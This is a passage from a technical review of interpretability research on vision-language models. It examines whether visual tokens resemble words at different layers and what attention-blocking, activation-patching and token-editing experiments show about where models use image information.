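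The choice of model matters. In Krojer and colleagues' experiment, the embedding lens worked far better with OLMo than with Qwen2, with LLaMA3 in between, although the encoders and training data were the same. Gemma and InternVL also differ in their middle layers under Wybitul and colleagues' method. But each study in the table used different models, so we can't tell how much of the conflict would remain if they all examined the same one.

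The **measure** probably explains more. An autoencoder has to rebuild the whole visual token, including its length and any component that all visual tokens share. Wybitul and colleagues subtract the shared component and then compare only directions. A visual token could easily fail the first test and pass the second, like the dog patch in the example above. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) supports this reading, since it finds that the image and text cones inside a language model differ mainly by a constant shift, which it estimates separately for each layer from loosely matched images and texts.

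This explanation is easy to test on Venhoff and colleagues' model by subtracting the average visual token at each layer, rescaling the remainder to match the usual spread of text states, adding the average text state, and applying the autoencoder again. If the autoencoder then fits early visual tokens nearly as well as text, the late convergence came from the differences in average and length. If it still fits them badly, their content differs from that of early text.

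The **reference set** could also produce the conflict, because the text changes with depth. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) use this idea to reconcile late alignment with the early matches of LatentLens. They argue that visual tokens are already rich in meaning when they enter the model, while the early layers mainly build up the meaning of the text, so the two can align only in later layers. In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 blocks, visual tokens changed little over the first ten layers. The cosine similarity between their representations in consecutive layers then fell gradually to about 0.91. Text tokens changed suddenly and substantially in the eighth block, where visual tokens showed no such jump.

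This fits the example of the word that turns towards a stationary visual token. The evidence that early visual tokens are rich in meaning is weaker. Shanbhag and colleagues picked a patch by hand and found that its nearest neighbours among the visual tokens were related patches. This shows structure among the patches, but not that they resemble text. The vision encoder would produce that structure anyway. For words at layer 0, they found that the neighbours of "car" or "ocean" were mostly variants of the same word, followed by meaningless fragments.

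If most of the change across layers is in the text representations, comparing visual tokens from layer 0 with text from each layer should give almost the same curve as comparing visual tokens and text within each layer. Shukor and Cord compared the connector's output with text at every layer and found that the similarity increased during training at all of them, but they didn't compare this curve with the same-layer one.

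### The search that would decide

Restricting LatentLens's search to the same layer (ℓ′ = ℓ) can test these explanations together. The best model to start with is the frozen Gemma of Venhoff and colleagues, who have published its weights, because it is the clearest case of late alignment. Running the same search on OLMo and Qwen2 with SigLIP would show whether the answer depends on the language model.

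The reference index for this run should contain every layer, including layer 0, with the same phrases at each. The usual judge would score the labels from a same-layer search and from a search of all layers. With 500 patches per layer, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. As a control, the judge should also score each patch with labels found for a different photograph. The early layers, up to about layer 4, would then distinguish three cases:

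| Same-layer search, early layers | Search of all layers, early layers | Conclusion for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| well above the control | well above the control | visual tokens resemble early text, and the autoencoder test missed it |
| near the control | well above the control | visual tokens resemble later text, and same-layer alignment really is late |
| near the control | near the control | early visual tokens don't resemble text from any layer |

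A researcher should run the same-layer search twice, once with the original vectors and once after centring images and text separately. If only the centred search finds fitting words in the early layers, the constant shift explains why Venhoff and colleagues and Wybitul and colleagues disagree. The researcher should judge the results by whether the words still fit the patches, not by the cosines, because a search of one layer can never find a closer match than a search that includes that layer and others.

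Krojer and colleagues have already used the embedding lens to partly answer this question for layer 0 in their models. Their answer differs between OLMo and Qwen2, so the result for Gemma may not hold for every frozen language model.

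## Where interventions show that visual information is used

Researchers test whether a model relies on the resemblance between visual tokens and words by changing the visual tokens, or other positions' access to them, and checking whether the answer changes. Almost all of these experiments used models whose language model had been fine-tuned. The clearest evidence of word-like visual tokens at the input comes from models whose language model was frozen, so the two kinds of result may not describe the same behaviour.

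### Present, readable and used

Suppose someone asks the colour of a red bus in a photograph. Three questions apply to the visual tokens at any layer.

| Question | Test | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the colour present? | train a classifier or an image decoder on the visual tokens | it recovers "red" |
| Is the colour readable as language? | apply a lens | one of the labels is "red" |
| Does the answer depend on it there? | change the visual tokens at that layer | the answer changes |

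The tests can give different results even for a single vector. Suppose the token for a red bus is (1, 3) and the token for a blue bus is (−1, 3). Suppose also that the word "bus" has the direction (0, 1), that no word lies near the first axis, and that later blocks copy only the first entry to the text positions. A classifier can recover the colour from the sign of the first entry. A lens returns "bus" for both tokens, with a cosine of 0.95, and never a colour. For the red bus, setting the second entry to 0 removes the label but leaves the answer as "red", while reversing the sign of the first entry changes the answer to "blue" but leaves the label unchanged. A fitting label could therefore be a side effect, as one LatentLens reviewer suspected.

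### Removing tokens and blocking attention

The simplest intervention is to remove tokens. In 2024, Neo and colleagues took photographs with an annotated object and replaced the object's visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, a fine-tuned model, with an average visual token that contains nothing about the particular picture. The model's accuracy in identifying the object fell by more than 70%. Information about an object therefore enters the language model mainly at the object's own patches, even though the vision encoder lets all the patches exchange information. The experiment doesn't show which layer uses this information, because a token replaced at the input is missing from every layer.

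Attention blocking can target individual layers. In each layer, attention computes scores between positions and turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the attending position gets no information from the other position in that layer.

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (*What's in the Image?*, 2024) applied this to InternVL2-76B, which has 80 blocks and a fine-tuned language model. They asked it to describe 80 COCO photographs and stopped the words of the request, the generated words, or both from attending to the visual tokens. Another language model then listed the objects in the normal and altered descriptions, and the two lists were compared using an F1 score. For example, if three objects match, six are missing and three are new, precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/9, so the F1 score is 0.4. The lists are not fully consistent,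 so even a harmless change scores only about 0.8.

When the generated words had no access to the visual tokens in any layer, F1 was 0.4. The model could still name the main objects because the positions of the request already held a summary of the image. When those positions had no access, F1 fell to 0, and the model sometimes replied that it couldn't describe images. But when Kaduri and colleagues allowed access only in layers 20 to 40, a quarter of the layers, in the middle of the model, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81 in every set-up, about as high as the measure goes.

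That conclusion applies only to naming objects, which is all F1 measures here. It also concerns only where text positions collect visual information. The visual tokens still passed through all 80 blocks and attended to one another, so the first 19 blocks may have prepared them.

### Patching hidden states from another image

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies hidden states from one run into the other, at a chosen layer and chosen positions. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a variant that uses a single image. The researcher adds strong random noise to all the visual tokens at layer 0, which ruins the answer, and then restores one component at a time.

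*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) defines a useful score for the effect. Let M be the log-probability of the original image's answer minus that of the other image's answer. With M_o for the original run, M_c for the run on the other image, and M_p for that second run after patching in states from the original,

R = (M_p − M_c) / (M_o − M_c)

If the three margins are 4, −2 and 1, R is 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the difference. A score of 0 means the patch has no effect.

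Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, patched nine models, all with fine-tuned language models. In a typical run, they asked a model for the colour of a banana recoloured blue. They took the hidden states at one middle layer from a run on an ordinary yellow banana, inserted them into the blue-banana run, and checked whether the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". The table gives the range over the nine models, with 100 images each.

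| Positions replaced | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Visual tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text positions only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

Replacing the full sequence, as in the first row, can't show that the chosen layer is special. If every position takes its state from the yellow-banana run, the remaining blocks repeat what they computed in that run, because the question is the same. The model then has to begin its answer as it did for the yellow banana, whichever layer the researchers patch. The flip rate stays below 100% because some models already answered "yellow" for the blue banana or gave a third answer.

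The second row is better evidence because changing only the visual tokens leaves the text positions with any information they have already received from the blue banana. In seven of the nine models, this patch was still at least 97% as effective as replacing everything. At that depth, the answer evidently depended on information that the text positions had not yet received from the visual tokens.

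The exceptions were Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, where the narrower patch was 70% and 81% as effective, respectively. This may be because more of the colour had already reached the text positions by the time the patch was applied. In the published examples, the patch comes at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2, but at layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5. However, LLaVA-OneVision kept 99% of the effect, even though the image's colour also overtakes the usual one fairly late in that model.

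Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that patching the last position, the standard method for text models, fails for vision-language models. The failure may be due to the choice of layer. After a patch in the middle of the model, the last position can still attend to the blue banana's visual tokens in every remaining block. After the final block, the last position's state alone determines the next word, so replacing that state must change the answer. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) finds that when text descriptions replace images, patching the final token in late layers recovers the answer in all its models.

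Choosing the pair of inputs carefully can also make a patch more informative. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) counts a patch as successful only if the model was wrong before the patch, the other input has a different correct answer, and the patched model gives the right answer for its own input. This rules out patches that merely carry over the other input's answer.

### Swapping the image in one block

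When a model generates text, it stores two vectors for each earlier position in each block: a key, which helps determine how much attention the position receives, and a value, which attention copies. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, replace the visual tokens' stored vectors in one block with those from another image. Unlike a patched hidden state, the replacement doesn't carry over to later blocks. The table shows which image's vectors the generated words would attend to in three blocks if the intervention were at block 12.

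| Intervention at block 12 | Block 5 | Block 12 | Block 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the visual tokens entering the block | original | new | new |
| Swap the stored vectors of the block | original | new | original |
| Remove the visual tokens from this block on | original | none | none |

In one run, Qwen2.5-VL described a picture of a cat holding a sign that reads "Language". A second picture showed a dog and the word "Vision". After a swap at layer 24, the model described a cat with a sign reading "vision". After a swap at layer 18, it described a dog with a sign reading "Language".

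Shi and colleagues measured such effects with pairs of images they built to differ in one respect. They tested every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 blocks and a fine-tuned language model.

| Ability | Difference between the images | What counts as a change | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | number of objects | a different number | layer 12, 87.4% |
| Locating | position of one object | a box that fits the new position | layer 18, 100% |
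| Reading | the written word | a different text | layer 22, 92.8% |
| Recognising | object or blank image | the answer "no" | layers 0 to 10, with some effect almost throughout |

The result for locating is the most convincing, because the model had to give the position from the new image. A different number or text could also appear if the mismatch merely disrupted the model. The exact layers are also uncertain, because the paper's introduction places counting in layers 14 to 16 rather than layer 12. But the order is the same, with recognition first, then counting, locating and reading.

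The swap happens during generation, after the question positions have already collected information from the original image. It can therefore miss image information that reaches the answer through those positions, which carried a summary of the image in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment.

Removing visual tokens from the last blocks tests the order on ordinary benchmarks. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on POPE (whether an object is present), TextVQA (reading text in photographs) and MMMU (exam questions with images).

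| Blocks at the end without visual tokens | POPE | TextVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 86.3 | 74.1 | 50.8 |
| 8 | 86.2 | 15.3 | 50.6 |
| 12 | 79.5 | 13.8 | 50.2 |
| 18 | 37.1 | 12.2 | 45.8 |

Without visual tokens in the last eight blocks, the model recognises objects as well as before but can hardly read text. An experiment that scores only object recognition, like the one on InternVL2, would miss this loss. The MMMU scores are harder to interpret. The model may get what it needs from early layers, or it may answer many of the questions without using the image. Distinguishing these explanations would require a score with no image.

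LLaVA-1.5-7B, also fine-tuned, stops using the image earlier. When only the first half of its 32 blocks have visual tokens, its POPE score falls slightly, from 86.4 to 86.0, but its TextVQA score falls from 47.2 to 18.1.

### Doing without the early layers

Blocking attention to the image in the first few layers usually makes answers worse, but this doesn't establish that the model uses visual information there. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found another reason, which is that blocking increases the attention weights on text. Suppose a text position gives 60% of its attention to visual tokens and 40% to text. If a researcher blocks the visual tokens, the weights on the text must add up to 1 again, so each becomes 2.5 times as large. This changes the layer's output even if the visual tokens contributed nothing useful.

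To separate the two effects, they moved all the attention on visual tokens to one randomly chosen visual token. This keeps the attention weights on the text unchanged but makes the other 575 patches unavailable. The table gives GQA accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 61.95 |
| Attention to visual tokens blocked, blocks 1–7 | 57.18 |
| That attention moved to one visual token, blocks 1–7 | 61.51 |
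| Attention to visual tokens blocked, middle blocks | 51.73 |
| That attention moved to one visual token, middle blocks | 49.42 |

Moving the attention restores almost all of the lost accuracy in the early blocks but doesn't help in the middle blocks, so the model depends on the content of particular patches there.

A further test largely rules out the possibility that blocks 2 to 7 get the gist of the image from the one random patch, which could contain it because the encoder has mixed the patches. When the attention went to the system prompt instead, average accuracy over four benchmarks and two LLaVA-1.5 models was 72.1, compared with 72.6 normally. A visual token seemed necessary to take up the attention only in block 1, where blocking all of them lowered the average to 65.2.

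In later blocks, visual tokens are again unnecessary for this kind of question. Discarding all of them from layer 20 on lowers GQA accuracy to 59.13%, but discarding them from layer 26 on leaves it at 61.91%.

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a model around this pattern in *HiDrop*. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the visual tokens enter at the ninth block and leave at the 25th. In between, the model discards more and more of them. It matches the original's performance with about 90% fewer visual tokens, and training is up to 1.72 times as fast. This shows that a model can learn to work without visual tokens in its early blocks. A model trained without this change might still depend on them there, because HiDrop's training could adapt the connector and the language model to the late entry.

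Wu and colleagues also examined LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining it. They paired the same instruction with different images and compared the hidden states of the instruction's words. These states were nearly the same across images in the early layers and began to differ strongly in the middle layers. The early similarity is a direct sign that little visual content reaches the text in those layers.

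### What attention weights leave out

In InternVL2-76B, generated words turned out not to need access to the image in the first five or so layers, even though they give it the largest share of their attention there. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Fan, Zhao and colleagues masked the 10% of visual tokens that received the most attention in the first two blocks, and GQA accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The same tokens received high attention whether the question was about a dog's colour or the presence of a scooter.

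Attention multiplies each token's weight by its value vector, so the weight alone does not determine how much the token contributes. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 10 contributes one of length 0.5, more than eight times as long. Even a large contribution may have no effect on the answer if later blocks are insensitive to its direction.

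Attention weights also don't show when visual information reaches the generated words indirectly. In InternVL2-76B, the request makes up less than 5% of the sequence but receives over 60% of the generated words' attention after the first few layers. Much of what those words get from the request can be visual information that its positions collected earlier.

Attention weights can still be useful. In blocks 9 to 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking the 10% of visual tokens that received the most attention lowered GQA accuracy to 54.09%, while masking the 10% that received the least left it at 61.93%. Only an intervention could show that the weights are informative in these blocks but not in the first two. Fan, Zhao and colleagues therefore chose about ten visual tokens to keep by removing each token from the attention calculation and measuring how much the output at the last position changed. Keeping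 these tokens gave 61.3% on GQA, compared with 60.3% for the ten with the highest weights. On MM-Vet, which requires longer answers, the scores were 31.9 and 25.4.

### Attention heads that turn patches into words

The attention in each block consists of several heads that work in parallel. If a head attends to a position with hidden state a, it writes W_O W_V a to the attending position, where W_V and W_O are learned matrices. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, built a lens from the heads that copy written words out of images:

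1. Place random English words on photographs and ask the model to transcribe them.
2. Apply the logit lens to each head's output at the last position, and average the probability of the right word over 1,024 images.
3. Keep the 10% of heads with the highest averages.
4. Add up their matrices: L = Σ W_O W_V.
5. For any hidden state a, apply the logit lens to La.

The experiments used Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-O-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, none of which has a frozen language model. Replacing the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages removed the models' ability to transcribe words, while doing the same to an equal number of random heads from late layers did less damage. The heads also work on patches without text. Redirecting them to a bird's wing made Qwen3-VL-8B answer "feathers".

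This verbalization lens gives fitting labels from layer 0 on, where the plain logit lens mostly gives noise. Feucht and colleagues compared it with LatentLens using the same kind of automated judge, on 100 photographs and six layers per model. The verbalization lens led by 40.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, but the two lenses scored about the same on the other three models.

The lens comes closer to measuring what the model uses than a nearest-neighbour search does, because it returns what the model's own attention heads would copy from a visual token. But most of these heads are in late layers, and in normal operation a late head never attends to a layer-0 state. A good label at layer 0 therefore means that the content is already in a form those heads could use, but doesn't show that any part of the model uses it at that point.

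The editing experiment tests use directly. For a word c with output row u_c, the researchers compute a direction v_c = L⁺u_c, where L⁺ reverses the strongest part of L. To replace one concept with another, they change each visual token a to

a* = a − λ v_rem + αλ v_add,  with λ = (a · v_rem) / ‖v_rem‖²

For example, let a = (3, 2, 0), v_rem = (1, 0, 0) and v_add = (0, 0, 1). Then λ is 3, and with α = 4 the edited token is (0, 2, 12). A token that contains none of the old concept has λ = 0 and stays the same.

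After such an edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described a photograph of an ant as an iPod with a reddish-brown finish like the ant's, resting on a green plant stem. Qwen3-VL-8B described a tractor as a revolver modified to look like a car, which accounted for the wheels and driver still in the picture. On 256 images, these edits worked better than edits made directly with the output rows.

In these two fine-tuned models, the descriptions depend on the directions that the lens makes readable. This largely answers the reviewer's objection to LatentLens, although the evidence comes from a different lens and from models that weren't frozen. The edits are strong: they work best when α is above 1, and in the small example the edit makes the token vector more than three times as long. They also apply to every layer at once, so they can't show where the model uses the concept.

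### Errors made with the evidence present

Information can also be present and readable without determining the answer. *Encoded but Unused* estimates how often this causes errors in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which both have fine-tuned language models. The questions ask for an object's colour, material or shape. At each visual token of the object, the logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, and the score is the share of wrong answers that rank below the right one. If the right answer, "red", ranks 40th and "green", "blue" and "yellow" rank 25th, 300th and 900th, the score is 2/3. A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers to predict whether evidence for the right answer is present.

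By this test, the right evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the classifier can be wrong, the study also calculates a lower bound from versions of the images in which the evidence is harder to see, for instance because the object is blurred:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share in the altered images)

The bounds are 77.5% and 61.0%. They hold if the classifier finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as in the altered images. For LLaVA, the figures imply that the classifier found nothing in about 69% of the altered images (0.156/0.225).

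The classifier has an advantage over the model because it uses only the visual tokens inside the object's annotated box, whereas the model has to find the object itself. Some of these errors may therefore come from attending to the wrong place. An intervention that increased attention to the object's region supports this explanation, because it corrected errors twice as often where the classifier had found evidence as where it hadn't.

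Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, tested whether visual information was present without relying on words. They used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B almost always answered questions about these pictures incorrectly. The researchers call the models frozen only because the weights stayed fixed during the test; all three language models had earlier been trained on images. They trained an image decoder to redraw ordinary photographs from the visual tokens at the last layer, then gave it the tokens of the altered animals. People who counted the legs in the redrawn pictures found the altered number in 93.4%, 97.8% and 97.8% of cases, respectively.

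A decoder can add structure that is not in its input. In *Do You Remember?* (2026), faces redrawn from a language model's hidden states first seemed to keep their outline, but a control experiment showed that the outline came from what the decoder had learned about faces. Li, Li and colleagues guarded against this by training their decoder only on real photographs. Such a decoder should tend to draw the normal number of legs, so the wrong number must come from the visual tokens.

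The text positions can't use the visual tokens from the last layer. But under causal masking, those tokens depend only on the visual tokens at earlier layers and on any fixed text in front of them. So if the number of legs can be recovered from the last layer, the visual tokens as a group must have contained it at every earlier layer, though it may not have been in a form that the text positions could use.

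Nooralahzadeh and colleagues provide the only such evidence from a frozen language model. It comes from BLIP-2, one of their ten models, which they didn't patch. A classifier identified a recoloured object's colour in BLIP-2's early layers about as confidently when the model wrongly gave the object's usual colour (0.797) as when it answered correctly (0.812). Only 32 of the 493 answers were wrong in this way, and BLIP-2 condenses the image into vectors that don't correspond to patches, so the result is weak evidence about individual visual tokens.

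### Readable early, used later

Visual tokens can be readable at the input and still be used in the middle layers. In Krojer and colleagues' frozen models, visual tokens change so little across layers that information readable at the input can still be present many layers later, when it is transferred to the text positions.

The delay could come from the text. A position that has processed only the word "How" can't select the right patches, and later positions need several blocks to combine the words of a question. In LLaVA-1.5, Fan, Zhao and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last position and found "type" at layer 7 for a question beginning "What kind of" and "number" at layer 10 for one beginning "How many cars". By about that depth, the model represents the kind of answer required, and blocking access to the image starts to make its answers substantially worse.

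The model's use of visual information in the middle layers might also explain why training favours early visual tokens that resemble text from those layers. *HiDrop* gives this idea some support, because it feeds the connector's output straight into the ninth block, alongside text that has passed through eight. In OLMo with SigLIP, visual tokens at the input also most resemble text from layer 8. The models and training differ, so the match at eight may be a coincidence.

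Fan, Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that the early blocks adapt the encoder's features to the language model, which would be unnecessary if the connector's output already suited the middle layers. Their experiments don't show whether this is right. When they moved the text's attention to one visual token in blocks 1 to 7 and also stopped the visual tokens from attending to one another, GQA accuracy was still 60.78%. But the MLP in each of those blocks continued to change every visual token, so it could still have been adapting the features.

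One experiment on a frozen model would distinguish between the two views. A researcher could take OLMo with SigLIP, run the text through the first eight blocks normally, and insert the connector's output unchanged at layer 8, without retraining. In those blocks, the text would need something in place of the visual tokens to absorb its attention, such as the start token. If the captions stayed about as good, the visual tokens would need little processing in the early blocks. If the captions became much worse, even with the visual tokens rescaled to their usual length at layer 8, the tokens would need that processing despite being readable from the start.
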